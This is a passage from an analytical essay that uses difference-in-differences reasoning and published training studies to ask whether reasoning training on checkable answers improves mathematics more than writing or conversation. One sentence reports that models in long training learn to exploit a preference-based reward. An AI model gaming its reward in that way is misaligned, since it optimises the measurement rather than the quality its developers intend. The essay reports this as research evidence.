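Mathematics gained most here as well. GPT-4.5's improvement on AIME is 42% as large as o1's in percentage points and about half as large in log-odds. Willison gives GPT-4.5's training cut-off as October 2023, before the 2024 contest, so leaked problems are not an obvious explanation.

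The rest of the ranking looks different from o1's. Factual recall rose almost as much as mathematics, and the two programming tests rose much less than either. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in all three classes of query, whereas o1-preview's win rate in personal writing was below 50%. The gains from a bigger chat model were therefore spread far more broadly than those from reasoning training, though the gain in mathematics was still large.

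A triple difference puts a number on this by subtracting GPT-4.5's advantage on AIME from o1's.

| Comparison test | AIME advantage, GPT-4o to o1 | AIME advantage, GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU for o1, MMMLU for GPT-4.5 | 62.3 | 23.8 | 38.5 |
| GPQA | 38.4 | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| SimpleQA | 62.6 | 3.1 | 59.5 |

After subtracting the trend among chat models, 29 to 60 points of o1's lead in mathematics remain, so that trend can't easily account for the whole lead. But every comparison test in the table has an answer key, so we can't conclude anything about writing from the remainder.

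The subtraction probably removes too much. It is correct only if whatever else changed between GPT-4o and o1 favoured mathematics as much as the changes between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model, o1 had no comparable increase in pretraining to correct for. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 partly on data derived from smaller models. It says this improved conversation and control over the model's responses, but doesn't say whether any of the smaller models were reasoning models. If any were, GPT-4.5 received a little of the treatment too. The subtraction could instead remove too little if o1 had extra mathematics data in mid-training that GPT-4.5 lacked.

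GPT-4.5 may also be an unrepresentative chat model. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had meant it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the expected jump across the board. A more successful chat model might have improved more in every domain, or improved more evenly across them.

The phrase "without reasoning training" is ambiguous. It could mean the same base model with that stage left out, in which case nothing would have changed in any domain. It could also mean that OpenAI instead spent its resources on the best chat model it could build, which GPT-4.5 roughly approximates. The first meaning suits a question about what the training does to a model. The second is a better baseline for the claim that AI now improves fastest where answers can be checked, because people who say this are usually talking about progress in general.

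### The trend before o1

Earlier models provide another test of parallel trends. If mathematics and code were already improving faster than other domains before September 2024, part of the later gap would have appeared even without reasoning training.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. Progress on that measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

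"Roughly" matters here because April 2024 is five months before OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI's index scores for the leading chat models of the time suggest that these models had already begun to improve faster.

| Leading chat model | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
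| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The best chat model's score rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4 and by 6.2 points in the next seven months. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out twelve days after o1-preview, too soon for its developers to have learned much from OpenAI's model. Epoch AI reports that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. The 6-point rate is close to the average from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, a period in which scores barely rose in the first year and rose much faster in the second.

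This evidence is fragile because the 90% confidence intervals for these scores are mostly 4 to 9 points wide, and GPT-4 was such a large advance that slow progress in the following year may not mean much. Still, the evidence is a reason not to credit reasoning training with the entire acceleration. On the same index, o1 scores 13.9 points above GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scores 8.8 points above it, so a larger chat model achieved nearly two-thirds of o1's gain.

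#### By domain

A single index can't show whether some domains were already moving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closest to a breakdown by domain. It fitted eight kinds of trend to each of four measures and checked how well they predicted later models. The Capabilities Index, METR's measure and an index built from several mathematics tests all accelerated. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for chat models and one for reasoning models, with a jump between them and progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models.

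The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML, did not accelerate with reasoning models, even though it is a checkable test. Models get five attempts to write working machine-learning code without external tools, and a program scores the results. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. It also warns that only about a year of data predates reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect.

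None of the four measures covers writing or conversation. Epoch AI notes that the three showing an acceleration lean towards mathematics and programming, which are easy to check and which AI companies have deliberately targeted. The measures are therefore good evidence of a break in the trend for mathematics, but they provide no trend for the harder-to-check domains in the comparison.

Sprague and colleagues' results allow a small test of the earlier trend across domains. They include two Meta chat models of similar size, Llama 2 7B from July 2023 and Llama 3.1 8B from July 2024, both released before o1. The table gives each model's accuracy with a chain of thought.

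| Category | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.2 | 47.8 | +30.6 |
| Knowledge | 46.6 | 74.1 | +27.5 |
| Common sense | 50.9 | 73.4 | +22.5 |
| Soft reasoning | 37.6 | 56.2 | +18.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 35.4 | 51.6 | +16.2 |

Mathematics was already improving fastest, by 3 to 14 points more than the other categories, and it also improved most in log-odds. One pair of small models can't establish a general trend, but a trend in this direction would make a simple difference-in-differences estimate too large. Symbolic reasoning improved least. If answer keys or explicit steps were enough to bring faster progress, it should have been near the top, so the cause was probably something more specific to mathematics.

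Most of the mathematics gain from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 appeared only when the models wrote out their steps. When they answered immediately, scores rose by 6.7 points in mathematics and 21.5 in common sense. Chain of thought raised Llama 2's mathematics score by 7.9 points and Llama 3.1's by 31.8. Developers may have been training chat models on worked solutions well before o1. If so, prompting is a less reliable placebo than it appears, because the benefit of thinking step by step partly reflects earlier training in mathematics.

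To estimate the earlier trend well enough to correct the o1 comparison, researchers would need to test several families of chat models from 2023 and 2024 on the same mathematics, code and writing tasks. They could still do this because many of those models have open weights.

### What developers chose to work on

AI companies choose how to divide staff, data and money among domains, and a domain that gets more of all three should improve faster whether or not its answers can be checked. Differences in investment may therefore be a separate cause of the gap between verifiable domains and the rest.

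Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave unusually direct evidence of this at a developer town hall in January 2026. Users had complained that GPT-5.2's writing was harder to read than GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that Altman replied "we just screwed that up" and explained that the company had "limited bandwidth" and had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports the same remarks. Users complained about the writing even though GPT-5.2 scores 15.7 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's benchmark index, which is a very large gain.

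Altman's explanation is about GPT-5.2, which was released more than a year after o1, and doesn't establish how OpenAI divided its effort in 2024. It also explains a lack of progress better than a decline. If OpenAI merely neglected writing, its quality should have stayed the same, unless the technical training harmed it or GPT-5.2 has a smaller base model than GPT-4.5, whose size may have helped its prose.

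Companies choose their priorities by what customers will pay for as well as by what a program can check. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered GPT-5.5's improvements strongest in coding, computer use, general office work and early scientific research. Much office work has no answer key, but customers pay for it. Programs can check code and customers also pay for it, so coding is a poor domain for separating the two influences.

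Effort and checkability are also hard to separate because checkability can attract effort. A company may invest in mathematics because automatic scoring makes progress quick to measure. Checkability then causes faster progress partly by attracting resources, and a company that spent as much on writing might improve it more than past trends suggest. If a company instead invested in coding because coding products sell, checkability may have contributed much less than the gap between domains implies.

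The most useful cases are those where developers' effort did not match checkability. WeirdML is checkable, but developers apparently did not target it, while the last stage of R1's training targeted general requests that have no answer key. In both cases progress matched developers' effort, although neither result is conclusive.

Altman also expected later GPT-5 models to write better than GPT-4.5, which could provide another such case. Writing would be no easier to check than before, so a large improvement after OpenAI moved staff and data to it would suggest that effort contributed to the gains. To estimate how much effort contributed, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI spent on writing and on mathematics, and it has not published those figures.

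## Whether training in one domain raises scores in others

The fourth premise is that training on the rewarded tasks did not affect scores in the comparison domain. If it raised those scores, the estimate is too small, and if it lowered them, the estimate is too large.

Researchers can't use commercial models to measure how large the spillover is, because o1's gain in law, for example, could come from training on mathematics or on law. To separate the two, researchers test one model in several domains before and after training it with rewards for tasks in only one. Since nothing else changes, any change in an untrained domain's score is spillover.

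### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba, only on mathematics, using about 47,000 problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. The other learned by supervised training, in which it imitated long solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer, so both copies relied on the same answer key. The table gives percentages for ten of the 12 tests.

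| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| **Other reasoning** | | | |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | |
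| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Averaged over all four tests in each group, reinforcement learning raised mathematics by 26.2 points and the non-reasoning tasks by 7.6. Supervised training raised mathematics by 22.1 points and lowered the non-reasoning tasks by 24.5. With the non-reasoning tasks as the comparison, the estimates are

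> reinforcement learning: 26.2 − 7.6 = 18.6 points
>
> supervised training: 22.1 − (−24.5) = 46.6 points

Supervised training raised mathematics scores less, but its difference-in-differences estimate is two and a half times as large because it lowered scores in other domains so much. The same effect probably contributed to the impossible 110-point estimate for the Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's data, since that model was also trained by imitation.

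Huan and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how far training had moved each copy's choice of words from the base model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability. On IFEval's instructions, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 for another copy that had imitated shorter solutions. In the response to one request for a resignation email, supervised training changed the ranking of 158 tokens, compared with 14 for reinforcement learning. Many of the 158 were deliberating words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". This makes sense because reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model already gives, while imitation pulls it towards another model's habits even where they are useless.

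#### The transferability index

To compare many models, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index, which uses relative gains (each gain divided by the old score):

> index = 100 × average relative gain in another group / average relative gain in mathematics

An index of 100 means that the other group improved by the same proportion as mathematics. If mathematics improved, a negative index means that the other group got worse. Among more than 20 published models, those trained by reinforcement learning generally scored higher than those trained by imitation.

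A weakness of the index is that it divides each gain by the base model's score, which inflates gains on tasks where that score was low. The copy trained by reinforcement learning has an index of 29.3 on the non-reasoning tasks, but without CoQA it would be 4.6. Its 18.2-point gain on CoQA counts as 182% because the base model scored only 10.0, while its 6.3-point gain on MC-TACO counts as 9%.

The copy that imitated shorter solutions is a more extreme case. Its index for other reasoning is 741.5, although it got worse at both coding and the medical exams. Its ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of 548%, while its average relative gain in mathematics was only 18%. Without ACPBench, the index would be −25.

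The ACPBench gain may not reflect better planning. The base model scored 10.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and all three trained copies reached 65–69%, including one that gained only 3 points on AIME 2024. The base model was probably failing to give its answer in the expected form, which any of the three kinds of training would fix. With ACPBench and CoQA excluded, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores by an average of 9.5 points on the other reasoning tests and 4.0 points on the non-reasoning tests, so the spillover is much smaller than it first appears from the table.

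#### Other starting models

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, also found losses after reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1 on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its mathematics score rose by 3.1 points, but its scores on tests outside mathematics fell by an average of 1.8. When they started from the chat model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead, the mathematics score rose by 6.5 points and scores on the other tests rose by 1.4.

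The difference-in-differences estimates for these two runs are almost identical, at 4.9 and 5.1 points, even though the second model gained twice as much in mathematics. The estimates are close because spillovers lowered scores in the other domains in the first run and raised them in the second.

In the first run, scores fell on tests of medicine, law, finance and fact-checking but rose on code. Hu and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on questions from such knowledge-heavy subjects, and it got better at mathematics and worse at the knowledge tests. Rewarding correct answers in a domain therefore doesn't guarantee higher scores there, even when the questions have reference answers.

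Training in either mathematics or code seems to raise scores in the other more reliably, at least in larger models. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes two runs with the same 24-billion-parameter model.

| Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (implied by the reported gains) | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| Mathematics only | 62.5 | 38.3 |
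| Code only | 49.7 | 42.7 |

Training on mathematics raised AIME scores by 30.3 points, while training on code raised them by 17.5. The 12.8-point difference is the extra benefit of rewarding mathematics itself. The same kind of difference can be calculated from Olmo 3's separate runs. Within the mathematics run, subtracting the 15.6-point gain on code from the 30.3-point gain on AIME gives 14.7 points, less than half of the effect on AIME.

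Other training recipes give less favorable results. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often reduced coding performance. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), training on code alone gave the best coding scores but carried over to other subjects less well than training on mathematics alone.

### Domains that need their own training data

The strongest evidence that spillover varies by domain comes from a study in which every task has an automatic reward. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a collection of 92,000 training examples in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation tasks, a model must work out a short program's input or output without running it. For each domain, the researchers trained a separate copy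 of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples, then repeated the experiment with the 32-billion-parameter version.

Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when the copy of the model had trained on a different domain. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved substantially only after training on the same domain, although the larger model's table scores also rose a little after training on other domains. Having checkable answers was therefore not enough for a domain to benefit from training on another.

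Cheng and colleagues present these results mainly as a coloured grid, with the colours rescaled for each test, so the grid shows which training raised scores on each test most but not whether the best and worst runs were 2 points apart or 50. The scores of their final models give a better idea of the size of the differences. On zebra puzzles, in which a solver deduces who owns what from a list of clues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains scored 39.4. Two models that other groups had trained on mathematics from the same base model scored 1.0 and 0.6.

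In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the gains themselves for a similar experiment on a newer, smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained each copy on 5,000 examples. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Training domain | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
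| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic raised MATH-500 scores by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 points from training on mathematics. Mathematics training raised logic scores by only 9.0 points, compared with 76.6 from logic training. With logic as the comparison domain, the estimated effect of mathematics training on mathematics would be 25.7 − 9.0 = 16.7 points. With mathematics as the comparison domain, the estimated effect of logic training on logic would be 76.6 − 24.2 = 52.4 points.

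The gains in the first two columns are probably inflated. Yang and colleagues' copies started at 36–42% on MATH-500 and ended at 58–66%, but another group measured 71.6% for the same base model with no additional training. The starting scores on GPQA, around 10%, are again well below what random guessing would score. Much of the apparent spillover may therefore come from learning to present answers in a form the grader accepts, a concern Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also raised about training with random rewards. This can't explain the logic result as easily, because the copies trained on other subjects still scored only 26–33% in logic, compared with 97.7% for the copy trained on logic.

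The order of training also matters. A copy trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, but further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%, and training on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic gave 40.0%. The same mathematics data can therefore raise or lower science scores depending on when the developer uses it, so an outsider who doesn't know the order can't tell which way the estimate is wrong.

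#### Pretraining exposure

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining. Pretraining data contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so base models already have many of the relevant skills but use them unreliably. Reinforcement learning on almost any reasoning task makes them use those skills more consistently. The data contains far fewer zebra puzzles, so models must learn to solve these by training on them directly.

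This would also help explain why random rewards raised some Qwen models' mathematics scores. It fits a result in *REASONING GYM* (2025), where training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8% although performance on the games themselves improved little. The model was presumably familiar enough with algebra that almost any training would raise its scores.

But Cheng and colleagues inferred, rather than measured, how much of each domain the base models had seen, and difficulty could plausibly explain instead why some domains gained more from training on others. MATH-500 gained from training on other domains much more readily than AIME did, and easy programming tests gained more than LiveCodeBench. Exposure to mathematics as a whole can't explain a difference between two mathematics tests, unless contest problems count as a separate, less familiar domain.

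The difficulty of the training problems also affects the spillover. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on a full set of mathematics problems and another on a harder subset. The copy trained on the harder subset scored higher on AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, an easy programming test (73.1% against 82.3%). The estimate for AIME relative to HumanEval is therefore 15.1 points higher with the harder problems, but 9.2 of those points come from the lower HumanEval score.

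*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested the effect of exposure directly by pretraining models with only 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem could be written as a story set in a zoo, a school or elsewhere. The researchers varied how much of the pretraining data used one of these settings, and included only the simplest problems from it. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to every model, with half the problems in that setting.

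Reinforcement learning failed in that setting with 0% or 0.1% exposure. With 1%, it worked even on problems that needed 20 operations. This is good causal evidence that exposure matters. But the reinforcement learning included problems from the rare setting, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn a barely familiar domain by training on it, rather than whether it benefits from training elsewhere. The 1% threshold also may not apply to a large model trained on ordinary text.

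The two studies are consistent if a model's prior exposure to a domain has roughly three levels. A model that has seen nothing of the domain doesn't improve even when rewarded on its tasks, one that has seen a little improves only with training data from that domain, and one that has seen a lot also improves from training in other domains. This is an inference from very different experiments, and nobody has tested all three levels in one model.

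"Exposure" is also hard to measure in a commercial model whose pretraining data are secret. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring the base model's abilities instead. The two measures are how often the model produces a complete correct solution in many attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when the problem has already been broken down. In experiments on three small models, some could do every step reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training and so never earned a reward. A short period of supervised practice in combining the steps made the reinforcement learning effective.

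Researchers could use these measurements to choose a comparison domain. Before training, they could match mathematics problems with logic problems that the base model solves equally often in, say, 100 attempts, and whose steps it carries out equally well. If mathematics still gained more from training on a third subject, something other than the model's initial abilities would have to explain the difference.

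### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

The reinforcement learning experiments so far all rewarded answers a computer could check. They don't show whether the checking itself causes the gains in checkable domains, and they provide little evidence about conversation, where people can't supply an answer key. The usual comparison is between a mathematics model and a chat model, which differ in both their training prompts and the source of their reward.

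In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the training prompts from the effect of the reward. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and number of updates. Each copy's prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions on a range of mostly scientific subjects, or open-ended requests, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from a checker with an answer key or from a reward model without one. The open-ended requests had no answer key, so copies trained on them used only the reward model.

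The table gives the main results. AIME is the average for 2024 to 2026, and a model judge scored the last two columns.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
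| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics with a checker and chat with a reward model reached almost the same score on MATH-500, 79.8% and 79.2%, but very different scores on AlpacaEval 2, 29.9% and 61.2%. Since these two copies differ in both prompts and reward, the copy that trained on mathematics with a reward model is needed to tell which mattered:

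> checker to reward model, same mathematics prompts: −1.0 on MATH-500, +4.4 on AlpacaEval
>
> mathematics to chat prompts, same reward model: +0.4 on MATH-500, +26.9 on AlpacaEval

For MATH-500, neither change made much difference. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, yet training on the chat prompts raised the score by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for training on mathematics with a checker. Yin and colleagues examined the wrong answers and found that better formatting accounted for only about a point of these gains. The gains on HumanEval are harder to interpret. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base starts at 32.9%, far below the 4-billion-parameter model's 58.5%, which suggests that the base models' scores partly reflect trouble with the format.

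The choice of reward affected conversation scores most when the prompts allowed both good and bad responses. Replacing the checker with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts and 12.7 with web questions. More training with a checker didn't make up for the lack of a reward model. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained on 230,000 web questions with a checker, scored 30.3%, about the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

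The two copies trained on identical mathematics problems provide half of the factorial experiment needed to test how much checkability matters. Removing the answer key took away only 1.0 of the 8.2 points gained on MATH-500 and 1.8 of the 6.6 gained on AIME. In this experiment at least, most of the gain in mathematics did not depend on a checker, but conversation improved only when the reward measured its quality.

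One objection, which Yin and colleagues suggest themselves, is that the reward model may partly act as a checker. People usually prefer correct answers, so a model trained on their preferences learns something about correctness. If so, information about correctness would still matter but wouldn't have to come from an answer key, which would count against the simplest version of the verifier's law. A run with random rewards would show how much of the gain needs no such information, but Yin and colleagues did not include one.

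#### The same training from three starting points

A raw base model is a poor stand-in for GPT-4o, which could already hold a conversation. Yin and colleagues also applied the same mathematics training, with a checker, to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and to the copy of Qwen3-4B that had already been trained on chat, and these runs show how much this difference matters.

| Starting model | Change on MATH-500 | Change on AlpacaEval 2 | Estimate |
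|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +8.2 | +25.6 | −17.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +3.2 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after chat training | +1.2 | −9.0 | +10.2 |

The estimates rank the three models in exactly the wrong order. The model whose mathematics improved most has the lowest estimate, because learning to answer mathematics questions also taught it to answer questions in general. On Arena-Hard, about a quarter of the base model's responses ran to the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. The model that already answered well could not improve in this way, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

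After mathematics training, the chat-trained copy's score fell on only one of the two conversation tests. On the other, Arena-Hard, it rose from 79.4 to 80.2. Still, the large positive spillover appears only in a model that could barely converse, so it probably doesn't apply to the step from GPT-4o to o1. For a chat model, the spillover from mathematics to conversation could be slightly positive, zero or negative.

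### How far the results extend

Yin and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion parameters, and each run lasted only 60 rounds of updates. In DeepSeek's experience, long training works better with automatic checks than with a preference reward, because models learn to exploit the preference reward. A reward model that nearly matches a checker after 60 rounds might fall well behind it after thousands.

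Yin and colleagues also limited responses to 3,072 tokens during training and did not use thinking mode. Their best AIME score was 15.7%. Huan and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens and reached 55.7% on AIME 2024, though with a larger model. Long reasoning is a central part of what o1 added, and most of the benefit of a checker could come from it. Results from short answers also don't show what happens when developers train a model to think before it writes.

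A checker may well help most on the hardest problems, and the AIME scores offer some support for this, but this experiment can't establish it. Training on mathematics with a checker led to a score of 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for training on chat with a reward model. General-Reasoner-4B, which was trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts, scored 16.1%. But the advantage is small, and two runs of another configuration differed by 1.5 points because of the random seed alone. In the 8-billion-parameter model the order reversed, with 13.5% for the checker and 15.7% for chat, although the checker still led on MATH-500 and on a set of olympiad problems.

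The conversation scores depend on model judges. When Yin and colleagues replaced the original judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap on AlpacaEval between chat training and mathematics training shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. The order stayed the same, so the direction of the gap is fairly secure, but its size depends on the judge. Longer responses don't entirely explain the gap, since it persisted on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

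### Where the studies seem to disagree

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves performance on non-reasoning tasks, while Yin and colleagues conclude that it leaves the quality of open-ended responses low. Both can be right, because Huan and colleagues' non-reasoning tests have definite criteria for success, such as a reference answer or an instruction that a program can check, and none measures whether a person would prefer one response to another. Mathematics training also raised the base model's AlpacaEval score in Yin and colleagues' experiment, from 4.3% to 29.9%, which was low only compared with the score achieved using a suitable reward.

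Cheng and colleagues found that some domains need their own training data. Yin and colleagues found that the choice of prompts hardly matters for checkable domains, but they tested only mathematics, science and code, the three domains that gained from training on other domains in Guru. Yang and colleagues used the same 4-billion-parameter base model and included logic, where the choice of training data changed scores by more than 60 points. Yin and colleagues' finding should therefore be applied only to domains the model already knows well.

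The results for science are the hardest to reconcile. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised GPQA scores by 15.1 points in Huan and colleagues' experiment but left them unchanged at 43.4% in Yin and colleagues'. Longer answers and a larger model may explain the gain in the first experiment, since GPQA's physics and chemistry questions often need a series of calculations. Chance also plays some part, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions and Yin and colleagues' repeated runs differed by 4 points on it.

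For o1, the likely direction of the error therefore depends on which test is used as the comparison. Science and general knowledge are familiar domains, and reinforcement learning on mathematics helped them more often than it harmed them when it started from a base model. If o1 behaved similarly, using GPQA or MMLU as the comparison makes the effect on AIME look too small. The correction for MMLU can't be large, because o1 gained only 2.8 points there in total. If the comparison is a conversation test, the experiments don't show whether the effect looks too small or too large.

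## Writing as the comparison domain

OpenAI's trainers did not prefer o1-preview's personal writing to GPT-4o's, which helped make writing the standard example of a domain that gains little from reasoning training. One possible explanation is that OpenAI did not reward good writing during o1's reasoning training, so writing could improve once a developer did reward it. Another is that writing benefits little from explicit steps, so a long chain of thought would add little whatever the developer rewarded.

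If OpenAI didn't reward writing, writing is the untreated domain that a difference-in-differences test needs, but its lack of progress doesn't show that uncheckable domains are hard to improve. Researchers can tell whether the cause is the missing reward or the difficulty of the domain by changing the reward and the thinking independently.

### How much thinking adds

*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that think before answering with counterparts that don't. One of its tests, WritingBench, has more than 1,200 tasks, from fiction to legal and business documents, and a specially trained model scores each response on five criteria. HelloBench covers other kinds of long text, such as summaries, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges the responses. The table gives scores without and with thinking.

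| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 78.2 to 79.1 (+0.9) | 71.2 to 71.8 (+0.6) | 78.8 to 79.0 (+0.2) |
| HelloBench | 79.8 to 80.4 (+0.6) | 71.9 to 72.2 (+0.3) | 77.4 to 78.0 (+0.6) |
| MATH-500 | 88.2 to 97.5 (+9.3) | 86.8 to 96.4 (+9.6) | 92.2 to 98.8 (+6.6) |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 to 73.9 (+49.3) | 20.9 to 67.3 (+46.4) | 43.9 to 87.5 (+43.6) |

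With AIME as the rewarded test and WritingBench as the comparison, the difference-in-differences estimates are 48.4, 45.8 and 43.4 points. An insensitive writing test is unlikely to explain these estimates, because WritingBench separates weak models from strong ones. Qwen3-4B scores 67.4 on it and GPT-5 scores 85.9. Going from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-8B adds 4.4 points, about seven times as much as thinking adds to Qwen3-8B.

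None of the three pairs isolates reasoning training, though. The two Qwen3-30B-A3B models are separate releases with different post-training. For Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues used one model and changed only the system prompt, so that pair measures the effect of test-time compute. DeepSeek V3.1 is newer than R1-0528 and can also reason at length, so it is a poor "before" model. These results are therefore stronger evidence that thinking adds little to writing than that reasoning training adds little to it.

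### What models do while they think

Liu and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' chains of thought, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the steps into five types: checking an answer, backtracking after a mistake, setting subgoals, working backwards from the goal, and summarising progress. On MATH-500, checking and backtracking were common and helped the models reach correct answers. On WritingBench, both were rare, and the models mostly planned the piece by setting subgoals.

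This is only suggestive, because Claude also decided which steps had helped. Both explanations could account for the pattern. In mathematics, a model that rechecks its work gets more answers right and earns more reward, so training strengthens the habit. If nobody rewards good writing, training doesn't strengthen the model's habit of rechecking its work when it writes.

But models may also be bad at finding faults in prose. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested whether models could find the expressions that human readers had marked as not working in a passage. The models scored below 20 out of 100 on F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the real faults and raises few false alarms. They scored above 40 at finding expressions that readers considered original. A model that can't recognise a weak sentence won't gain much from rereading its draft. Checkability could therefore matter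 while a model is answering as well as during training, since a long chain of thought is most useful when the model can tell whether its work is right.

### Training a model to revise

To test whether the missing habits held writing back, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to reflect and revise. A writer model drafted a response, and a judge model scored it against a rubric and listed its faults. The writer restated the criticism as its own thoughts, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that", and revised the draft. The researchers kept revisions that raised the score and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 3,000 of the resulting examples.

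The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts. DeepSeek V3.1 compared each response with a good reference response and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The full version also rewarded reflections that found a real fault, proposed a suitable correction and led to a change in the final text. The model's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8. The researchers also trained versions that left out parts of the method.

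| Training given to Qwen3-8B | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8 |
| Imitating only the revised final answers | 76.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 78.4 |
| Imitating a larger reasoning model | 78.8 |
| Imitating a larger reasoning model, then reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
| Imitating reflection and revision | 80.7 |
| Imitating reflection and revision, then reinforcement learning | 82.2 |
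| The same, with a reward for good reflections | 83.8 |

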